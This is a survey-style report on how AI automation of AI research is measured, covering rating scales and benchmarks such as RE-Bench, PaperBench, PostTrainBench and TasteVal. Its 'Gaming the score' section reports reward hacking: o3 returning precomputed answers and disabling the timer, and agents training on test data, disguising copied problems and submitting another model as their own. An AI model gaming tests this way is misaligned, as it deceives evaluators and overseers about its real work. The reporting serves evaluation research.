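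The two sets of ratings also describe different organizations. The ZGCM team rated one workflow built around a small model, in which agents could use a shared collection of tested scripts, checklists and debugging notes. Epoch AI tried to estimate what is typical of frontier companies, which train far larger models on far larger clusters. An L4 rating for monitoring the small model's training run may not apply to a run that costs a hundred million dollars.

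### How the cut of tasks changes the total

With 11 categories, each rating has to cover many different tasks. The nine contributors gave model evaluation seven ratings of L4, one of L3 and one of L1, and part of that gap could be because they had different tasks in mind. For example, the ZGCM team built a test of 2,503 short questions that runs in two or three minutes without human help. While it was being built, though, experts had to settle disputes, inspect patterns of failure and approve changes to the questions and the scoring, because AI models working alone could repeat their earlier assumptions or overlook errors they had in common. Someone thinking of running the test would reasonably say L4, while someone thinking of deciding what it should measure might say L1.

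The ZGCM team's experimentation category has the same problem because it combines designing, launching, monitoring and analyzing experiments. Owen's interviewees considered monitoring one of the easier tasks to automate and analysis one of the hardest. An L4 rating for the whole category may mean that agents now analyze results well, or that people's ratings mostly reflected launching and monitoring runs. *ZGCM-1* warns against treating autonomy in a narrow subtask as autonomy across the whole category.

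A finer list like Epoch AI's reduces this problem but creates another, because the share of tasks counted as automated depends on how the list divides the work. Epoch AI hopes that an improved version could show the fraction of tasks that AI has automated and how it grows. Suppose a list has two entries, writing experiment code at level 4 and choosing experiments at level 1, so half the tasks are at level 4. If the list's makers split the choice of experiments into four decisions, all at level 1, the share drops to a fifth, though neither the AI nor the work has changed. Epoch AI's finer division of tasks related to research taste could have this effect if those tasks rate low, which seems likely.

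Such effects can be large in real data. In the ZGCM ratings, two of the 11 categories, or 18 percent, are at L4. The team also groups the categories into seven domains, one with three kinds of data work and another with three kinds of infrastructure work. Two of the seven domains, or 29 percent, are at L4. If each of the 11 categories were given the level that most contributors chose for it, 55 percent would be at L4.

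Trends over time are also hard to measure because Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks depends on a forecast of when AI will take over each part. As AI improves, Epoch AI will learn more about where those boundaries lie and will want to redraw them. Shares computed from the 2026 list and a revised 2028 list wouldn't be comparable unless someone also rated the old list again.

### Weighting by time or importance

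Counting every entry once gives each the same weight, which is also a choice. A researcher might spend 70 percent of working hours implementing and running experiments, 20 percent analyzing results and 10 percent choosing what to try. If AI leads only the first task, it leads a third of the tasks by count and 70 percent of the work by hours. If experts instead attributed 50 percent of success to choosing what to try, 30 percent to analysis and 20 percent to implementation, AI would lead 20 percent of the work by that weighting.

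Economists have ready-made weights for the tasks in ordinary jobs. *Who Delegates to AI?*, for example, uses O*NET's importance ratings, so that central tasks count for more in an occupation's score than marginal ones. Neither the ZGCM team nor Epoch AI's essay attaches weights to its tasks, so someone would have to collect them for AI research. The interviews suggest that weighting tasks by hours would give different results from weighting them by importance, because researchers spend little time on the choices they consider most consequential. Both kinds of weights would also miss waiting time, which takes up six of the ten weeks in the Muon project and isn't part of any researcher's task.

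Averages have a different weakness because the levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Two tasks at level 4 have the same average as one at level 3 and one at level 5, but one task in the second pair no longer needs a person at all. The ZGCM team publishes average ratings and warns that small differences between them mean nothing.

A total also may not show how the automated tasks are distributed across projects. If AI leads a quarter of all tasks, those tasks may be spread over every project, with people making decisions in between, or they may make up a quarter of the projects from beginning to end, with no person making decisions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, want companies to report Epoch AI's levels for each category of task and to flag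 any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic already uses the levels to describe its own work.

### Present use and ability

Both sets of ratings mix what AI can do with what people let it do. On Epoch AI's scale, level 0 means both that nobody uses AI for the task and that AI would add nothing. But a company may keep agents away from its largest cluster for security reasons, even though they could run it well, and the scale has no level for a task where AI would be useful but isn't used.

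The ZGCM team set out to judge how much responsibility agents can take on, but the difference between L3 and L4 often depends on a rule about approval rather than on the agent's ability. In deployment, an agent is at L3 if a person has to approve full releases and consequential rollbacks, and at L4 if it handles them by itself within authorized limits. A cautious manager could therefore keep an excellent agent at L3 indefinitely, and a reckless one could raise a poor agent to L4 even if the model had got worse.

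Economists have tried to use separate labels for the tasks AI could do and the tasks people use it for. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) combines human judgments of which O*NET tasks are exposed to AI with records of conversations in which people used AI for those tasks. Of 17,925 pairs of an occupation and a task, only 2,347 had a label from the conversation data. Of these, 1,626 were labeled augmentation, where AI helps a person, and 721 were labeled automation. The other 87 percent aren't necessarily tasks AI can't do. Some are physical, and for others people may use a different product or none. An equivalent for AI research would give each task two numbers, one from tests and one from usage records. Epoch AI suggests that its list could help sort internal usage logs into activities such as writing experiment code or deciding what to run next.

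Even perfect ratings of both kinds would only describe how people do research today. Epoch AI points out that some of its tasks could disappear, since AI systems may not need to write memos for one another. New tasks could appear, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. AI could then be doing most of the research while several tasks on the list remained at level 1. Conversely, every listed task could reach level 5 while checking the agents' work, which isn't on the list, had become most of the job.

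## The task types in automatically scored benchmarks

Ratings depend on how people remember and describe their work with AI, whereas a benchmark tests an agent working on a task alone. Its designers first have to decide which parts of research can become scored tasks, so every benchmark also divides research work into parts it tests and parts it leaves out, which the designers usually don't list.

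### Improving a model on a given dataset

MLAgentBench, one of the earliest of these benchmarks, has 13 tasks. In each, an agent gets a dataset and a description of the problem, usually with a starter program, and must build a better model. The tasks range from CIFAR-10, an old collection of small labeled pictures, to BabyLM, a research challenge in training language models on little text. Huang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the final model beat the starter program by more than 10 percent. The best agent in their 2024 results, which used Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 37.5 percent of the time. Success rates ranged from 100 percent on well-known older datasets to 0 on recent competitions that may not have been in the model's training data, so memorization may explain some of the successes. The 10 percent threshold is also crude, since a starter program that is already 95 percent accurate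 can't improve by that much.

The US government's AI Safety Institute (US AISI, 2024) used a finer scale when it tested OpenAI's o1 on nine of the tasks, with 0 percent set at the starter program's score and 100 percent at the best human score on a public leaderboard. Each attempt ended after 100 messages or two hours of running tools. o1 averaged 48 percent, and the best comparison model averaged 49 percent.

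The institute also dropped four tasks that had little or no starter code, because agents took a long time to get a first version working, and expanded the instructions so that agents wouldn't waste time finding out how they would be scored. Both changes make the test better at measuring how well an agent improves a model, but they remove the work of setting up a project and deciding what counts as success, which a researcher can't skip.

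*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The team started with 5,673 finished competitions and removed those organized by community members, which left 586. They screened these by hand and kept the 75 that were relevant to current work, had grading they could reproduce, and had data they could sensibly split again into training and test sets. They estimated that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 in under two hours, not counting training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15.

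In the tests, an agent had 24 hours and one GPU to produce a file of predictions. A program grades the file and determines which medal, if any, it would have won against the original human competitors. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10 percent. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. Only nine people have ever won medals in as many as 75 Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score would be extraordinary, although agents often have newer tools than the competitors had.

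The best setup on MLE-bench in 2024 was o1-preview running in AIDE, a program that keeps prompting a model to improve its solution. It won a medal in 16.9 percent of attempts, and in 34.1 percent of competitions if it could try each one eight times. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8 percent with a general-purpose agent program, so the scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Extra hardware made almost no difference, which suggests that the 2024 scores didn't measure skill at using compute. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1 percent of attempts without a GPU, 8.7 percent with one and 10.2 percent with two, and in the logs that the researchers read, it never tried to use the second GPU.

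By January 2026, a system called Leeroo had the top medal rate on Wizwand's third-party tracker, *Machine learning engineering on MLE-bench (All)*, at 50.67 percent. AIDE's rate was 17.12 percent. MLE-bench lets entrants choose their own hardware and running time, so better hardware or longer runs may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI, which built the benchmark, acknowledges that its tasks have clear problem statements, clean data and simple metrics, according to the news site The Decoder. Kaggle competition organizers supply all three, so an agent never has to choose what to predict or how to measure success. *FML-bench* (2025) raises a different concern, that chores such as formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning.

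### Eight hours against human experts

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, comes closer to the work of an AI company. Its seven environments include writing a fast kernel, shortening the run time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, training a language model with only a few permitted operations, and building software that helps a model solve programming contest problems. The tasks have no set point of completion, so the agent tries to get the best score it can before time runs out.

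Human experts did the same tasks for comparison. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they had eight hours per task and were told to maximize their score. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. In METR's original results, agents were ahead at first, but people overtook them as both got more time.

Raw scores come in different units, so RE-Bench rescales them. If s is the agent's raw score, s₀ that of the starting program and s₁ that of a reference solution, the normalized score is

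(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

which gives the starting program 0 and the reference 1. For the fine-tuning script, the raw score is the logarithm of the seconds it takes to run, as the task text that BlueDot Impact reproduces explains. The score only counts if the trained weights stay within a set distance of those of a reference model. Suppose, with invented times, that the starting script takes 300 seconds, the reference solution 100 and the agent's version 150. The agent then scores

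(ln 150 − ln 300) / (ln 100 − ln 300) = (5.011 − 5.704) / (4.605 − 5.704) ≈ 0.63.

On a linear scale of seconds, the agent would have scored 0.75. The logarithmic scale gives equal credit for equal proportional gains, so going from 150 seconds to 75 is worth as much as going from 300 to 150. An agent that reached 75 seconds would score 1.26, because scores aren't capped at the reference solution's level.

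The score depends heavily on the choice of reference. If 1 stood for the best human result, as in the US AISI tests, and the best person had reached 60 seconds, the same 150-second run would score 0.43. In a 2026 index of four AI research tasks, the testing company Vals AI gives 0.5 for matching a reference result and 1 for the theoretical best. A score of "50 percent" may therefore mean very different levels of performance on two benchmarks.

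METR's later work converts RE-Bench scores into passes and failures. The pass mark is the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. If that average were 0.6, the run above would pass and one at 0.59 would fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a data page that uses METR's run logs, gives these pass rates: 9 percent for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19 for o3, 38 for GPT-5, 62 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97 for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the last jump may come from the pass mark, since a small gain can lift many runs from just below it to just above. But with a model from early 2026 already at 97 percent, pass rates on this benchmark can't show much further progress.

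Beating the average eight-hour attempt is a real but narrow achievement. METR chose each problem and its metric in advance, so the agent works out how to improve a given metric without having to judge whether it is worth improving. The time limit also rules out tasks that require days of training.

### Replicating a paper, criterion by criterion

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a larger task, replicating a published paper from scratch. An agent gets one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference, with some clarifications from the paper's authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write its own, along with a script that reruns the experiments. The graders then run this script on a fresh machine with one GPU, which makes it easier to spot results that the agent typed in. PaperBench sets no limit on time or compute, but in the main tests agents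 had 12 hours and one GPU.

RE-Bench can score most tasks with a function that returns one number. Starace and colleagues argue that no such function could cover a whole replication. They wrote a tree of requirements for each paper instead, which took several weeks per paper and the help of one of its authors. The branches split the work into smaller parts until each one ends in a yes-or-no criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these criteria, of three types:

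- **Code development:** the code appears to implement a requirement correctly.
- **Execution:** a particular step happened when the script ran.
- **Result match:** the output supports a particular finding in the paper.

Every part has a weight for its importance, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the parts below it. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1, and each has one criterion of each type with equal weights. The agent writes and runs the main experiment correctly but gets different results, which earns two thirds. For the minor one it only writes the code, which earns one third. The total is

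(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 4 ≈ 58 percent,

although the agent hasn't reproduced a single result. This is deliberate, since partial credit lets the benchmark register gradual progress, but it means that a PaperBench score isn't the share of findings that an agent replicated.

The separate criteria also show that agents found it easier to write plausible code than to get it to run and produce the right results. o1 scored 43.4 percent on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and 24.4 percent on the full benchmark.

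An ordinary program can't check whether code "appears to implement" a method, and a human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. PaperBench therefore uses a language model as the judge. For each criterion, the judge gets the paper, the tree of grading criteria and the ten files it has ranked as most relevant, then marks the criterion as met or not met. With OpenAI's o3-mini, this costs about $66 per attempt. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues compared its grades with their own on attempts at five papers. o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, where random guessing gets 0.49 and perfect agreement gets 1. The score falls when the judge passes work that should fail or fails work that should pass. Using o1 instead raised the score only to 0.84 and cost $830 per attempt.

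PaperBench falls between automatic and human grading, because people set the criteria and a model applies them. The model's grades differ from those of human graders on about one criterion in six. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but systematic errors would bias the score, for example if the model tended to accept code that merely looks right. Starace and colleagues suggest testing model judges with submissions designed to fool them.

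In PaperBench's main 2025 results, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. As agents did on RE-Bench, o1 started faster than people and made most of its progress in the first hour, but people overtook it after about a day. In late 2025, OpenAI still used ten of the PaperBench papers and 30 of the MLE-bench competitions, but not MLAgentBench, to test GPT-5.2-Codex's ability to improve AI.

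Replication leaves out the riskiest part of research, because someone else has already had the idea, chosen the experiments and found that they work. The agent also knows what result to expect, which makes debugging much easier than it is in a new experiment.

### Benchmarks with named task types

Later benchmarks are more explicit about which kinds of research they cover. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 tasks into six types. Three involve making training data (data construction), selecting it (data filtering) and extending it (data augmentation). Loss design concerns the formula that training minimizes, and reward design concerns the rule that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning. Scaffold construction means building the software around a model that lets it act as an agent.

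Each task comes from an influential paper with public code. Wu and colleagues removed the code for the paper's main idea but left the program able to run, and the agent can fill the gap with any method. It can submit four times and sees its test score each time. A score near 0 means the agent's method is no better than the baseline, and a score near 80 means it matches the paper's method. Tasks take up to 36 hours, and agents can use several machines at once.

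An optional hint also reveals the idea, and with it an experienced researcher could get about 80 percent of the score. Running a task with and without the hint would help to separate the ability to come up with an idea from the ability to carry it out, which most of these benchmarks don't clearly distinguish. In the main tests, which gave no hints, agents using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better at code-driven work than at designing algorithms, where small mistakes can ruin a run. They also acted impatiently and managed computing resources badly.

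Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, cover only post-training but leave much more of it to the agent. It gets a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve it, and ten hours on one high-end GPU. It has to find or make the training data and write all the training code. With four models and seven tests, there are 28 combinations. The overall score is a weighted average in which each test has the weight

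1 / (score of the developer's own post-trained models − score of the untrained models).

These scores are 85.0 and 1.5 on function calling, in which a model calls other programs in the right format. They are 29.2 and 1.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. A point in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point in function calling.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 percent overall, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained models and 51.1 percent for the versions post-trained by their developers. However, the untrained models reach 18.1 percent if the prompt includes a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Agents' scores rose from 9.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent for Opus 4.6 within about six months, and newer models have come out since.

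Agents sometimes outperform professionals when optimizing for a single target. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But the agent could ignore every other skill, while Google needed a model that could do many things.

Nearly all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, and put their effort into data and settings. Only agents using Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a later step. The score alone does not show these choices. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) similarly criticizes most benchmarks for research agents for measuring final performance while giving little insight into the methods behind it. An agent that picked a good method can get the same score as one that patiently tuned an ordinary method.

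### What gets into a benchmark

The table shows how far the six benchmarks cover each of Owen's eight research tasks, which makes the gaps easier to see. The placements are illustrative.

| Owen's task | Coverage in the six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| High-level planning | None, because the designers choose every problem |
| Detailed planning | Some in all of them, and the most in PostTrainBench |
| Prototype engineering | Central to nearly all of them |
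| Performance engineering | Faster code in RE-Bench and two MLAgentBench tasks; better data in InnovatorBench and PostTrainBench |
| Debugging | All of them, but mostly bugs that the agent made itself |
| Organizing distributed training | InnovatorBench only |
| Monitoring training runs | Only runs that last hours |
| Analyzing results | Only as a means to a better score; none grades the agent's own conclusions |

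The pattern follows from how people build benchmarks. A task is practical to include if it is cheap to run many times and a rule can score the result. MLE-bench excludes competitions that its designers couldn't grade again, US AISI dropped tasks that were slow to set up, and InnovatorBench relies on papers with public code. These choices are reasonable, but together they select tasks that suit agents unusually well, so a high score is little evidence of how agents would do on the work they leave out.

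A benchmark score alone says little about how much of AI research agents can do. Suppose 30 percent of research work could go into a benchmark, and agents succeed at 90 percent of it. They could then do anywhere from 27 percent of all research, if they fail at everything else, to 97 percent, if they succeed at everything else. Only other evidence can narrow that range. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and not the choice of ideas, and recommend building more tests for the missing parts.

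Training probably widens the gap between models' performance on automatically scored tasks and on other research tasks, because models get the most practice on the scored ones. But automatically scored tasks can still be hard. *MLRC-Bench* uses seven competitions on open research problems that call for new methods, and scores the results with objective metrics. The best agent in its original tests closed only 9.3 percent of the gap between the baseline and the top human participants. Benchmarks can therefore include some research that requires original ideas, if someone has already defined the problem and the metric.

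Defenders of benchmarks can reply that much real AI research has the same form. An engineer at an AI company who speeds up a kernel wants the same output in less time, and a benchmark can test exactly that. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) uses real-world kernels and scores a solution above 0.5 only if it runs faster than a version already optimized by a group of AI agents, so a high score is direct evidence about the job. The agents worked in rounds and could build on any of the correct solutions from the round before.

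Benchmark scores are most informative when the test is as large as the real task. A kernel finishes in a fraction of a second, so a benchmark can run it at full size. Training a full-size model takes too much compute for a benchmark, so optimizers and data mixtures have to be tested on small models, and the gains may not hold at full size. High scores are therefore good evidence that AI can write kernels and similar code, weaker evidence that it can improve training methods, and very little evidence that it can choose a research direction.

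### Gaming the score

A model can cheat even on a kernel test, which compares a program's output with that of a trusted version and times the program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. As a result, it looked correct and almost infinitely fast. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

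o3 did this in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks. On RE-Bench it was more than 43 times as common, which works out at roughly 30 percent of runs, and on one task o3 eventually did it every time. METR suggests that it mattered that agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks are also harder and used different agent software. If METR is right, there is an awkward trade-off. Letting an agent check its own progress is part of what makes a task suitable for automation, and it also shows the agent what to attack.

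Misunderstanding doesn't explain o3's cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the kernel followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat on the fine-tuning task made almost no difference. METR knows of only one comparable case among its human participants, even though they had a financial incentive to score well.

A few such runs can distort an average. If an agent in the fine-tuning example copied finished weights in one second instead of training, its normalized score would be 5.2, about the same as the combined score of eight honest runs at 0.63. Capping scores at 1 would limit the effect on the average, but a cheating run would still get full marks. METR looks for such runs and excludes them from the results it reports, but says it may miss some.

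Agents also cheat when they build models. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to check the code and data from PostTrainBench runs, and it flagged 23 cases in which agents had trained on test material. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a science test ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems and in one case renamed functions in a way that hid the copying. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted the developer's finished model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, then did so about four and a half hours later, possibly because the rule was no longer in the text it could see. A flagged run gets the untrained model's score.

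Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. They may be right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so differences in how companies train their models could matter as much.

Catching cheating takes more than a scoring program. MLE-bench has a language model read agents' logs and uses software that detects copied code. SOL-ExecBench used an AI judge to inspect every solution that its agents submitted for the baselines. These judges make mistakes too. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs, looking for abnormally high scores and asking a model to read the transcripts, and each missed cases that the other found. Telling a clever optimization from a cheat can also require an expert who knows the task and reads the code closely. The problem persists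 with newer models. In 2026, METR found so much cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release that it couldn't give the model a score, according to the trade publication R&D World.

METR still considers measures such as loss and kernel speed more robust than anything available for alignment research, and the o3 case is compatible with that view. Outside the test, o3's program ran a real kernel at its actual speed, so an engineer using it would soon have noticed that the enormous speedup was missing.

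## Tests of open-ended research and research judgment

A program can time a kernel, but it can't determine whether an experiment was worth running or whether a conclusion follows from the data, so anyone testing agents on that kind of work must first decide what counts as success. Some experiments in 2026 judged agents' choices by the score they eventually led to. Others compared agents with a published human result or had experts grade the work. Expert grading is closest to how people judge research in practice, but it takes so much time that the samples are tiny.

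### Judgment measured in saved compute

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research designed *TasteVal* to measure judgment separately from coding skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. It is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers shouldn't come from programming ability. AI monitors read the messages in both directions, partly to keep the Researcher from leaving research decisions to the Coder.

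The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and modeling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one task they didn't use, a small-scale version of choosing a data mixture. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion of Mandarin Chinese down to 12 million of Zulu. It has to pick 500 million tokens to train a small model, and every language counts equally in the final loss. It must decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu text and how to filter out spam and cookie notices.

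A scoring program measures each submission on two sets of data, and nobody grades the individual experiments that led to it. The Researcher sees its score on the validation set, but the result depends on its score on the test set, which stays hidden. A choice therefore counts as right if it worked on data the Researcher couldn't tune to, regardless of what an expert would have thought of it beforehand.

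*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) measures taste with fewer resources, using 502 questions that each offer two options. Many models change their answer when the options swap places, so a model gets credit only if it answers correctly in both orders. Guessing independently in each order would earn 25 percent. The questions test whether a model recognizes the better option, but not whether it can come up with options, which a researcher also has to do.

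Each Researcher in TasteVal could use 40 hours of computing on one high-end GPU, spread over at most 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, and they couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is

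(GPU-hours the expert needs for a given score) / (GPU-hours the model needs for it),

where the given score is the final result of whichever did worse. If the expert finished at some score after 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged over six runs per task and then over the tasks.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
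| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts. It also cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a person. The intervals are wide because the multipliers vary so much from task to task, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

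A second measure, which compares only the final scores, looks less dramatic. These scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends can be real, because progress slows late in a run. If doubling the compute at that stage raises the score by 10 percent, a model that finishes 10 percent ahead of the expert reached the expert's final score with half the compute, so its multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean that its results were 2.3 times as good. The multiplier still matters for a company that is short of chips, because it measures saved compute. Forethought's interviewees were trying to estimate the same thing when they guessed at the benefit of better-designed experiments.

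The tasks remain much tidier than research at an AI company. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the designers chose the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the clear score matters by withholding the metric and the validation data on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the metric. In almost every run, the models built their own tests instead. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that fit its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

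### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI agents can develop a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each given 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO. Epoch AI scored each agent's improvement over the starting technique as a share of SDPO's improvement.

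Sol reached 35 percent on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the share fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Fable 5 reached only 2 percent, according to a longer report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026).

Newer models came out while the test was under way, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so a lack of ideas can't have been the agents' only problem.

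Results on one invention are limited evidence about AI research in general. SDPO is also a published success, and many human projects presumably never get that far. An agent can fall well short of SDPO and still match an ordinary research team with the same budget, but Epoch AI had no such team for comparison.

### Work that people have to grade

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra credit for GPUs and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the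 original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU systems that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in their own agent software. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both agents also got a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite their papers more clearly.

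The agents had no access to the answers, and people who had worked on the same question for months graded the papers. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favored their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Anonymous reviewing has problems too, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A bigger limitation is that no people worked on the questions for six days under the same rules, so the rejections show that the papers fell short of a conference's standard, but not that a human team would have done better in a week. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software on one of the questions, failed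 in much the same ways.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Epoch AI studies AI models and doesn't train frontier ones, so its tasks probably resemble the analysis in AI research more than the engineering. It also set the standard itself, and another employer might have accepted some of the work.

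Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is an earlier, more personal version of the idea. In February, an Epoch AI employee spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks. A task counted as done only if the person who usually did it would want to use the result.

| Task | Result | Forecast of success on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code's site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by late 2027 |
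| Write an article about given survey data | After about 40 comments on Claude Opus 4.5's drafts, starting again still seemed easier | 5% by the end of 2026, 50% by about the start of 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site and made up the footnotes | 10% by the end of 2026, 50% by mid-2028 |

These are one person's judgments after brief attempts, and a more skilled user might have got better results from the same models. The last task is dull office work that takes a person about two hours. It went at least as badly as the others, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for an agent.

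METR has tested models on both checkable and hard-to-score work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

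Models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but they remain weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is real AI research work, and the designs were graded by the people who would use them. But a count of useful designs stays at zero until the first success, so it can't show whether the designs are getting closer to being useful.

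### What went wrong, and what a check would catch

The researchers in Owen's 2024 interviews considered ideas harder to automate than engineering, so they would have predicted that AI's ideas would be weak. Some evidence supports this. Sol's technique mostly copied earlier methods, and Hong found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks. In *TasteVal*, an AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Some tuned a known recipe, others combined known parts, and a few modified one of the parts. None contained a part new to the literature. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned recipes, 72 percent combinations and 8 percent modifications. Tasks of this size may not require invention, in which case they can't show that models are worse at it.

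In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both reviewers noted that the agents' hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers had started with themselves, so the agents' first ideas were not the problem. A thorough literature search can show that an idea is old, but it can't supply a better one, so weak ideas reflect poor judgment.

Those agents fell short because they settled too quickly. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration with three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first method after five hours and ignored the other two. The other agent dropped each of its hypotheses after experiments too small to rule them out, then committed to a negative result. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Hong likewise found models relying on their first attempts.

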